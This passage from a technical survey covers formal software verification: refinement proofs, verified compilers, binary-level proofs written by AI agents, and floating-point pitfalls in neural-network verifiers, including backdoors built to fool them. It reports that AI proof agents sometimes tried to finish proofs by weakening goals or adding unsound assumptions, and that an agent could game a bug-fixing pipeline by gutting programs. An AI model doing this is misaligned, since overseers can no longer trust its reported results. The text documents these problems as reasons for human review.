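Refinement also doesn't guarantee that the program does anything. A program that halts immediately never does anything the model forbids, and neither does one that loops forever on steps that leave the model's state unchanged. Showing that something eventually happens (a liveness property) therefore requires a further proof that the program makes progress. The seL4 team proved that every system call returns. Hawblitzel and colleagues proved that their replicated server eventually replies to a client that keeps repeating its request. Their proof assumes that enough machines keep running at a minimum rate without exhausting their memory, and that the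 network eventually delivers messages between them on time.

### Generating the code or translating it

seL4's programmers wrote the C by hand and proved it afterwards, which let them tune it for speed. Another approach is to write and verify the model first and let a tool generate the code. HACL*, the older cryptographic library mentioned earlier, works this way. According to Bhargavan, its 245,000 lines of verified source in the proof language F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The generator becomes part of the trusted computing base, since a fault in it could turn a correct model into incorrect C.

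A generator that also produces proofs avoids this problem. The seL4 team wrote a small tool that generates C code for packing several values into one machine word. For each piece of code, it also generates a specification and a proof for Isabelle to check, so nobody has to trust the tool.

Generated code also has a practical drawback. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers distrust code they didn't write but will have to maintain. The paper therefore starts from the programmers' own code, written in the language Rust, and uses a tool called Aeneas to translate it into a model in Lean. Rust's compiler ensures that no part of a program can use a piece of memory while another part can change it. Aeneas can therefore replace "change x in place" with "return the new value of x", so the model doesn't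 have to describe memory.

One example is a function that takes a number x below 6,658 and replaces it with its remainder on division by 3,329. To avoid a slow division, it multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 bits, which leaves 0 or 1, and then subtracts 3,329 that many times. For x = 5,000, this leaves 1, so the result is 1,671. In the Lean model, each arithmetic operation either returns a number or fails because the result doesn't fit. The theorem states that for every x below 6,658, the function never fails and returns the exact remainder.

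Ho and colleagues applied the method to 16,680 lines of Rust, some from Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt and some experimental. One bug was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on keys. A function that compares two arrays should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1, and shifts the result right by 8 bits when it should shift by 16. A combined difference of 257 therefore gives 1 instead of 0. As a result, the program could return a value that depended on a secret, despite a check meant to prevent this.

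AI agents wrote most of the proofs, about 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. That is far below the cost of half a person-day per line, but the comparison overstates the savings because cryptographic functions have much less shared state than a kernel, and the estimate leaves out the years spent building the tools. People still have to review the theorems, because the agents sometimes tried to complete a proof by weakening its goal or adding an unsound assumption. Kleppmann had predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs much cheaper and that the hard part would become writing the right specification.

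### Trusting the translator

A translator can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues list Aeneas among the things they trust, along with hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions. They test parts of the translation by running the same code in Rust and in Lean and comparing the results.

*hax* (Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues) describes a similar approach, using the tool that Cryspen uses for libcrux. The tool translates Rust for several provers. There is no formal guarantee that the translation is correct, but here too tests are run on both sides of it. Rust's standard libraries also make verification harder, because they contain about 180,000 lines and someone has to model every part that a verified program uses.

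*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five small programs for which hax's model either differs from the Rust code or omits something important. In one of them, the difference depends on the compiler settings. An addition that overflows stops the program under typical debugging settings, but under typical release settings the sum wraps around, so 250 + 10 in a single byte gives 4. In hax's model, overflow always stops the program. The difference is harmless if someone has proved that no overflow can occur, but such a proof usually relies on conditions that the function's callers must meet, and an unverified caller may break them.

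Another program uses bit rotation, which hax's library did not define. The prover could not distinguish a rotation by 16 bits from one by 15, so a weakened version of the ChaCha20 cipher would also have passed verification. Kobeissi wrote these programs as demonstrations and did not find them in released libraries. Symbolic Software confirmed by experiment that hax does verify plain arithmetic and loops with fixed bounds.

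Asking a language model to read the code and write a formal model of it takes even less work, but does not by itself link the model to the code. Given the faulty array program, the language model may well describe a set, because the names "add", "remove" and "contains" suggest one. A proof checker will then accept the theorem that a number is gone after "remove", even though the real program, after removing one of two copies of 5, still returns "yes" when "contains" finds the other. Researchers have found language models making this kind of substitution with real systems.

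Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that mechanical translation has an advantage even when it goes wrong, since correcting one rule corrects every program the rule affects. They also see value in models written by AI, which are good at exposing bugs. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude formalise a software kit, then got 16 sets of fixes from a few prompts. But claiming that the code is correct also requires a proof that it refines the model. Once that proof exists, it no longer matters who wrote the intermediate layers, just as it didn't matter how the seL4 team obtained its executable specification.

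### What a finished proof is worth

seL4's second refinement step provides the best evidence of what refinement proofs catch. Before the proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places a programmer had forgotten to update, and many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero.

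Refinement also makes it easier to prove further safety properties. Each can be proved about the abstract specification, which is a third of the size of the C code, and refinement ensures that it holds for the code too. But every change to the code needs a new proof. For one new system call, this took less than a week. Another change involved under 5% of the code but affected so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

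The result still depends on the specification, on the formal account of the programming language, and on everything that turns source code into a running program. For the car, a refinement proof would rule out a reversed comparison in the source, but a faulty compiler could still introduce one. The proof would also have to define how the program's rounded numbers represent the exact distances and speeds in the control rule. If a stored distance of 36.0 m can represent a true distance of 35.9 m, R has to relate the stored value to both 36.0 m and 35.9 m, and the program may accelerate only if the rule allows it at 35.9 m.

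## Carrying the proof down to the compiled program

A refinement proof covers the source code, but the car runs machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. A compiler translates the source code into machine code and stores it in a file called a binary. The proof applies to the binary only if this translation is correct.

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program, because compilers often have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that avoid constructs whose meaning C leaves open. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the binaries, which should all give the same answer, so any disagreement exposes a compiler bug. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every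 compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

A compiler can also change what a program does without having a bug. C does not define what happens when a signed sum overflows, so compilers may assume that overflow never happens. If a programmer tries to detect overflow by testing whether x + 1 > x, the compiler may delete the test because it is always true without overflow. A proof that assumed the sum wraps around to a negative number would then describe a program with an overflow check that the binary lacks.

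An engineer can deal with these problems by using a compiler with its own correctness proof, checking each compilation separately, or proving properties of the machine code instead of the source.

### A compiler with its own proof

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy describes in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). It translates most of the C language into assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Its proof is in Rocq, a proof assistant then called Coq. The theorem has this form:

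if CompCert turns source program S into assembly program A without reporting an error, and no run of S has undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of A is one that S allows.

In other words, A refines S. If S refines the control rule, then A does too, and the braking theorem holds for the assembly code. The condition about undefined behaviour requires the source proof to rule out errors such as signed overflow. "Observable" covers the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, but not how long it takes. The compiler theorem also treats the stack as unlimited, so a stack overflow like the one in Verdi could still happen.

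Yang and colleagues ran Csmith against CompCert for about six processor-years. They found six cases of wrong code that came from CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. In one, a function returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, but the compiled program returned 0.

They also found a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the lower limit of −32,768 on one instruction's 16-bit offset field. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which was valid under the model used in its proof. The assembler, the program that turns assembly language into a binary, rejected it.

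Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. Using the same kind of input, Csmith found bugs in the optimisation stages of all the other compilers but none in CompCert's verified optimisations, which is strong evidence that the proof works where it applies.

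### Checking one compilation at a time

CompCert's theorem can be combined with a proof about the source only if both define C in the same way. The proofs about the seL4 kernel define C differently, notably its memory, and the kernel's developers also wanted to keep using the ordinary compiler gcc. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) therefore left gcc unverified and checked its output.

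Translation validation means proving, after a particular compilation, that this binary refines this source program. It doesn't matter how many bugs the compiler has, as long as none of them affected this program. For seL4 the work had three stages:

1. A tool translated each function in the binary into a mathematical function of the registers and memory. It also proved that this function describes the instructions correctly, according to a formal model of the ARM processor.
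2. The researchers converted the kernel's C functions, as the existing proof interprets them, into the same form.
3. A search program looked for points at which the two versions should agree, such as the start of each pass through a loop. It then asked automatic solvers whether the versions could diverge between one such point and the next.

Loops need the most care, because a compiler may rearrange them so that one iteration in the binary corresponds to two in the source. Once the search finds the right pairing, the proof is an induction over pairs of states, much like forward simulation.

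The method covered all the functions in the earlier proof, which came from about 9,500 lines of C, when gcc compiled them at its first optimisation level. At the second level, it could handle most of the kernel. The correctness of the hand-written assembly remained an assumption, as it was in the original proof.

Compiler developers use a lighter version of the idea. Alive2 is a tool for LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share. Given a function before and after an optimisation, it tries to prove that the second version refines the first, or to find an input that shows otherwise. For example, it should accept replacing x + 1 > x with "true" when overflow is undefined, but reject the change when sums wrap around, because x = 2,147,483,647 is a counterexample for 32-bit numbers. Alive2 follows loops only for a limited number of passes, and it works on LLVM's internal language,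 so it does not check the final translation into machine code.

A checker like this can fail by approving a wrong optimisation. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, explain why such failures are hard to find. Testing for them requires two similar functions that definitely behave differently, but LLVM's optimisations are nearly always correct, so the compiler rarely produces such pairs. The researchers made their own by generating a random function, changing it slightly, and running both versions. If the outputs differed on some input, Alive2 should reject the pair.

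They also got wrong optimisations from Minotaur, a program that tries huge numbers of faster replacements for pieces of code and keeps those that Alive2 approves. Most candidates are wrong, so Alive2 has many chances to approve one by mistake. The researchers compiled large open-source programs this way, because a mistaken approval would produce a faulty binary, which might then fail the program's own test suite. Neither search found much. Regehr still suspected that bugs could exist in features that neither method exercises, such as the attributes that programmers attach to functions.

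### Proving the machine code without the source

The remaining option is to prove the property about the binary itself. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base and works for any programming language. But the proofs are large, because machine code has no variables or types to organise them. AI systems that write proofs have made this much less of an obstacle, and three groups published results within three weeks in autumn 2026.

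Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem that began with OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem stated "this harness never crashes" as a theorem, and their AI agent proved it for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries.

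The pipeline in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compiles the library and the harness into one binary for RISC-V, an openly published instruction set that is simpler than those in most computers. The compiler inserts checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash, so a proof that nothing crashes also rules out silent memory errors. A program then combines the binary with formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process to produce the theorem to be proved, which is that the binary finishes normally on every input under 64 MB, whatever the modelled operating system returns. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines, and Rocq checks it.

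If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. An agent could abuse this by patching a program until it does nothing, so the pipeline penalises patches and logs them for review. The agent found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

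Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. Its read function limits each request to the total size of the data, when it should limit it to the bytes left. On 64 bytes of data, a first request for 40 bytes works, but a second request for 40 starts at position 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof that the harness never crashes is valid because the harness reads only once, but any ordinary program that reads twice triggers the bug. Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries that try every legal sequence of calls, though these are harder to prove.

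Google DeepMind chose to prove properties that matter more to users than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes work on libsignal, the library that implements the Signal messenger's encryption. One agent, guided by people, wrote the specification in Lean. Other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust.

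The properties include forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security means a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team proved that these properties hold against attackers with ordinary computers, under stated assumptions about the underlying ciphers. A separate proof shows that the initial handshake stays secret from an attacker with a quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, so it assumes nobody can break the encryption without the key.

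WPA2 had separate proofs for its handshake and its encryption. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead connect the security of a whole protocol to the instructions that carry it out, using code they did not modify.

They also tested their specification by reintroducing two historical bugs. The agents proved that each resulting binary violates the symbolic theorem. Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents gave up. But two bugs are a small sample, and the test covered only the symbolic specification. The proofs about ordinary attackers would need a similar check.

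The third result is for x86, the instruction set of most laptops and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a program that includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proof covers the program's run from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the programmer's own. At start-up, glibc checks the processor and selects the fastest available version of many routines. For strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, it chose a version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the test machine. The equivalent in musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

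The theorem therefore assumes a specific type of processor. On another, the same binary may run a different strcmp, which the proof does not cover. The theorem also assumes that every request to Linux for memory succeeds. It guarantees that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in the specified way, but it does not rule out a run crashing or getting stuck during start-up.

### From the verified binary to the one people run

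None of the three proofs is about the exact file that most users have.

| Proof | Verified configuration | Common configuration |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes in 239 harnesses | RISC-V; musl built into the binary; one thread; a fixed amount of memory; sometimes a patched library | x86 or ARM; glibc loaded from the user's system; whatever calls the application makes |
| Security of libsignal | AArch64; a small command-line program; one-to-one messages; key generation excluded | A phone app with group chats and its own build of the library |
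| Complete run with glibc | x86; glibc built into the binary; one type of processor; one thread | x86; glibc loaded from the user's system; many types of processor; often several threads |

Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging the differences in processor and C library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) also lists Signal's Android and iOS apps among the unverified parts. Most phones at least use the same instruction set as the proof.

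The RISC-V proofs are still some evidence about the x86 binary. An out-of-bounds array index usually comes from a mistake in the source, so proving that it can't happen on RISC-V makes it less likely on x86. But this inference goes from the RISC-V binary back to the source, then through a different compilation to the x86 binary, so users have to trust the compiler again, which the proof had made unnecessary. The source may also differ, since many libraries contain x86-specific code that a RISC-V build leaves out.

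An engineer who controls the device can avoid this by installing the verified binary itself and confirming that the installed file matches it byte for byte. Otherwise someone has to repeat the proof for the binary that will ship, which used to be impractical for most software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the whole project took a few weeks. That makes repeating the proof realistic, at least for programs of similar size on a processor that already has a model.

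### Testing the model of the processor

A proof about machine code depends on a model of what each instruction does. Researchers test such a model by running a chosen instruction from a chosen starting state on a real processor and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

This can catch, for example, a mistake in how a model handles left shifts. When a program shifts a 32-bit 1 left by 33 places, an x86 processor uses only the lowest five bits of 33, so it shifts by one place and gives 2. A 32-bit ARM processor shifts by the full 33 places and gives 0. A model that applies one processor's rule to the other is wrong, and a single test with 33 will expose the error.

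Fox and Myreen (2010), in *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture*, automated this process by connecting their proof assistant to ARM development boards. Reid (2016), in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture*, describes a five-year effort inside Arm, which designs the processors. Arm now generates an executable model from the same material as its printed manual, and Reid's team ran the model on the test programs Arm uses to check its chips.

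For RISC-V, many projects start from a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The Golden Model Task Group maintains this model, according to the Ethereum Foundation, which uses it for its proofs. The foundation lists the automatic conversion from Sail to Lean among the things those proofs assume to be correct. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) showed that Sail models are complete enough to boot operating systems such as Linux, a test that exercises many instructions together.

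*Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) illustrates why the testing is necessary. Its model came with 131 machine-checked lemmas about individual instructions, but the official RISC-V test programs still revealed places where people had misread the specification. A lemma based on the same misreading would not have revealed the error.

A model can also cover too few instructions. If it has no rule for an instruction, a run that reaches that instruction may simply stop there. "No run ever crashes" is then true of any program that reaches the instruction early on. Anthropic and Theorem avoid this problem by requiring each program to finish normally. A theorem like Leip's, which permits runs that get stuck during start-up, needs a separate check that at least one run gets past start-up.

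### Spectre and other things the model leaves out

Comparing registers and memory can show that a model represents them correctly, but it can't reveal effects that the model omits. The Spectre attack depends on such an effect, because it uses array reads that the processor starts before the bounds check has finished.

To exploit this, an attacker first supplies many valid indexes, so that the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an index that points to a secret byte. The processor wrongly predicts success, reads the secret, and uses its value to choose an element of a second array, which it loads into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, but the element stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each element. The cached element is the fastest to read, and its position in the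 array reveals the secret.

In an ordinary machine model, the check fails and neither read happens. The final registers and memory match the model's predictions, so Spectre doesn't contradict a theorem that the program never crashes, but it does invalidate any conclusion that the secret is safe. A proof about the binary doesn't protect the secret any better than one about the C code, because both models leave out the processor's guess. The Signal proofs exclude this kind of leak, along with others that depend on timing.

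One answer is to extend the model with a statement of what speculation may reveal, and then test real processors against it. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2022) did this for Intel processors. It ran random programs on pairs of inputs that should look the same to an observer under the stated rules, and checked whether they left the cache in different states. It automatically rediscovered Spectre and found variants that nobody had described. The model can also be extended to cover physical faults such as row-hammer. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) built LAPSE, a framework for 32-bit RISC-V programs whose machine model allows hardware faults, so a proof has to cover the runs in which they occur.

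### How much is left to trust

Leip argues that binary proofs greatly shrink the trusted base by removing the compiler and the formal definition of the programming language. A model of the processor and of Linux takes their place. Every later proof can reuse this model, so the effort of reviewing it benefits many proofs.

Keles agrees with the direction but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. He writes that the trusted surface is "still huge" because it includes the behaviour of both the machine and a Linux process, each of which needs its own validation. He adds that a proof covers all runs, so one mistake in any trusted part may invalidate it, whereas a bug report concerns a single run that anyone can reproduce.

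The Signal result supports both. The proof has about 250 lines for every trusted line, and nobody has to read the proof. But the 26,000 trusted lines would fill about 500 printed pages, whereas IronFleet's two main specifications came to 119 lines. Part of the trusted text is the machine model, which other projects can test and share. The specification of what Signal promises applies only to Signal, so other projects can't reuse the work of reviewing it.

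A smaller trusted base isn't automatically safer either. Millions of people have used gcc for decades, while Zellic and V12 began their project in mid-September 2026. Until others have tested the new models, replacing the compiler with one of them trades a large, familiar risk for a smaller one that few people have examined. For a short control program like the car's, compiling with CompCert is probably the better choice for now. It carries the proof down to the compiled program without a new proof for each build, and it has survived years of attempts to break it.

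## Arithmetic that differs between proof and machine

A correct compiler preserves the program's arithmetic, including any errors in it. The braking proof is about real numbers, but a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a theorem that holds for real numbers can fail for the stored ones.

Suppose the car's processor uses 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767, and the program stores speed in tenths of a metre per second. At 20 m/s the stored speed is 200, and the braking rule needs its square, 40,000, which doesn't fit. The processor keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which here means subtracting 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so 200 × 200 gives −25,536. The stopping distance v²/(2B) is then −21.3 m instead of 33.3 m. Even if the rest of the calculation is right, the required distance becomes −18.6 m instead of 36.0 m, so the rule lets the car accelerate at any distance from the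 obstacle. The error first appears at 18.2 m/s, or about 66 km/h, so tests in town traffic wouldn't find it.

Floating-point numbers have a far wider range but limited precision. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Both expressions equal 1 in real arithmetic. A proof that treats them as equal is wrong about this machine, even though the machine followed the floating-point standard at every step.

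### Rebuilding the model for a 16-bit board

*ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) deals with integer width in programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and alarms. Open-source verifiers for programs on these controllers assume integers of practically unlimited size and sensors that can return any value. But many Arduino boards have 16-bit integers and read analogue sensors through a 10-bit converter, which returns only whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.

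In one example, an alarm should sound when a tank is at least 80% full. The program multiplies the sensor reading by 100 and scales the result to a percentage. At a reading of 898 the tank is about 88% full, but the 16-bit product wraps round from 89,800 to 24,264, so the program calculates 23% and the alarm stays silent. The product can't exceed 32,767, so the percentage never gets past 32 and the alarm can't sound at any reading. With 32-bit integers, the verifier proves that the alarm works. Storing the product in 32 bits repairs the program, and the same change would repair the car's program.

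ESBMC-Arduino starts from a short description of the board, which gives its integer width, the resolution of its analogue inputs and outputs, and the kind of pin behind each address in the program. It then changes the verifier's model in four ways:

1. All integer arithmetic happens at the board's width, including the wrapping.
2. After each simulated sensor reading, the model assumes that the value lies within the converter's range.
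3. Analogue outputs stay within their own range.
4. An arbitrary value from the declared range replaces the result of any function that uses floating-point or other non-linear arithmetic. This is an over-approximation, since it allows everything the real function can do and more.

By the soundness theorem, the model can reach every state the device can reach, so, as with refinement, a safety property proved of the model also holds on the device. The theorem holds because the first change copies the device exactly, the fourth only adds behaviours, and the limits on inputs remove only values that the hardware never produces. This depends on the description of the board being correct. A stated input range that is too wide gives the engineer false alarms, while one that is too narrow makes the verifier skip behaviours that occur on the device, so the proof no longer covers it.

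Dantas and colleagues wrote test programs to isolate the effect of integer width. Two faulty programs, from a set that scales or accumulates sensor readings, were judged safe in the idealised model and on a 32-bit board but unsafe on three 16-bit boards. The corrected versions were judged safe everywhere.

The researchers also checked 123 programs written by other people, where the input ranges mattered more than the width. With 16-bit arithmetic but no limits on the inputs, the verifier reported 54 programs as unsafe. Every report was about subtracting a small constant from an input, as in IN1 − 5, which overflows only if the input is close to −32,768. Adding the ranges removed all 54 reports, but the verifier still couldn't complete a proof for these programs, so their verdict became "unknown" and the number proved safe stayed at 32. The method found no genuine defect in the 123 programs.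 A 10-bit reading overflows 16 bits only if a program multiplies it by 33 or more, squares it or adds up many readings, which these programs rarely did.

Those 54 alarms are false only if the inputs come from a 10-bit converter. The researchers gave every integer input that converter's range, but a value that arrives over a network could be negative or much larger. They also did not run the programs on physical boards, so the evidence for the board descriptions is Arduino's published code.

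### What a neural-network verifier proves

Rounding matters most in neural networks, which consist largely of long sums. An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the highest-scoring one. A network verifier typically proves robustness, meaning that every image within some distance ε of a given image x gets the same label as x. A complete verifier is designed to settle every such question, while an incomplete one is usually faster but may not reach an answer. Most verifiers of both kinds treat the network as a function on real numbers.

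SoftSign, a common neural network component defined as x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

Differences this small matter only near a boundary between two labels, but attackers can search for such a boundary. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, and found the permitted variation that came closest to changing the label. Then they randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002. They tried 64 images on five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard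 software library, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a label-changing variation that MIPVerify had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. The attack refutes the guarantee only for images chosen to lie at its edge.

An attacker who also designs the network can do much more. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify effectively used another order and got 0, so the verifier treated the neuron as permanently off. The researchers used this neuron as the switch for a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel makes the network change each answer to the next digit. That change is within the permitted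 distance of every image, so no image was robust, but MIPVerify found only 4.38% of the test images vulnerable, the same as for the original network.

Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion defends against the backdoor, because the two huge terms then no longer cancel. Either the backdoor stays off permanently, or the verifier can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of the test images. They expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

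Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough, because such a verifier's bounds may hold for the ideal result but not for the order of operations and precision that the deployed hardware uses. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes their attack as a backdoor triggered by the execution environment instead of an input.

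The sum of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 can make such a trigger. A careful verifier that cancels the large terms first gets the range [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. A machine using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that first adds 1 to 2²⁴ gets a sum of 0, which is outside that range. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. A network that uses this sum as a switch could behave well on the certifying laboratory's computer and badly on the customer's, with identical weights and inputs.

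### One bound for every order of addition

Zombori and colleagues concluded that a reliable verifier has to allow for every order in which the machine might add numbers. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as repeatedly picking two numbers and replacing them with their rounded sum until one number is left. There are more than 34 million ways to group ten numbers this way, and a neuron may add hundreds, so nobody can check every grouping.

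A single bound can cover them all. Each rounding multiplies a result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. In a sum of n products, every term goes through at most n roundings, one for its multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. This is true in any order. The computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the terms' absolute values),

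plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero, as long as nothing overflows. For 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 there are two additions and no multiplications, so the exponent is 2 and the bound is about 4. The exact sum is 1, so the machine's answer must lie between about −3 and 5, as both 0 and 1 do. The range is wide because the bound depends on the size of the terms, which is enormous here compared with the size of their sum.

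Murray uses this bound in a robustness check. Let m be the margin that the deployed network computes at x, meaning the gap between the score of the chosen label and that of a rival. Let L be a limit on how fast the ideal margin can change as the input changes. The check accepts x only if, for every rival label,

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within distance ε. The argument needs both because it moves from the computed margin at x to the ideal margin at x, then to the ideal margin at a nearby image, and finally to the computed margin there.

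E₁ and E₂ are sometimes needed even though L is usually a large overestimate and leaves room to spare. To test this, Murray used an earlier verifier whose formal proof assumes real arithmetic. A search at the usual distances found no false result for normally trained networks and ordinary images. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next. The two changes practically cancel in real arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the earlier verifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network labels differently, and the new check rejected all 24.

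It also rejects more images that may well be robust. The table gives the share of test images from three standard collections that each version of the check proves robust. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the bounds.

| Images | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
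| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

In 16-bit floating point, the check can't approve any images, which is a serious limitation because many accelerators use 16 bits or fewer for speed. The guarantee also has gaps. The computer-checked proof assumes one order of addition, although the textbook bound behind it holds for any order. The program that performs the check is unverified Python, and the theory doesn't cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

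### Exact arithmetic and fixed hardware

Another remedy is to reason about the machine's arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues wrote networks and their components as C programs and gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems about them. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, even though the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

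Integers make the problem easier, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. A quantised network replaces floating-point weights and signals with small integers. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, translates the exact behaviour of such a network into an optimisation problem, for use on processors that have only integer arithmetic. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit numbers never exceeds 12,845,056 in magnitude, so it fits easily into 32 bits, but it could overflow 16 bits, and then the tank alarm's problem would return. Quantising also changes the network, so its developers have to measure its accuracy again and verify the new version. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

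Engineers can also pin the deployment by fixing the processor, the software versions and the order of operations, and then verify that combination. Otherwise, according to *TAO* (2025), results can vary because the system reorders sums, merges operations or schedules them differently. Reproducible libraries can prevent this, but at what the paper calls "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". Pinning alone doesn't make a proof valid, because the verifier still has to model the pinned arithmetic. Engineers also have to repeat the work when a new processor or library changes that arithmetic. *TorchLean* (2026), a formal treatment of neural networks in Lean, defines finite-precision arithmetic precisely enough for proofs. It explicitly treats the fast 32-bit arithmetic of Lean's runtime as either a deployment assumption or a component that needs separate validation.

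Who made the network largely determines which remedy is worth the effort. If a trusted team trained it in the ordinary way, rounding is probably a minor risk at the usual distances, although Murray's search could have missed failures. If it came from an outside supplier who could have chosen the weights to fool a verifier, a proof in real arithmetic is poor evidence. The buyer should then insist on a bound that includes rounding and, unless the hardware is fixed, holds for every order of addition.

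## Testing the code against the model

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind a tamper-proof ledger in its Azure cloud, has 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merge about 16 changes a week. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, a refinement proof would take well over 100 person-years, and the code would change faster than anyone could repair the proof. AI has made proofs much less work, but CCF runs on several servers at once, and the recent large proofs about machine code cover only single-threaded programs, as *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) points out.

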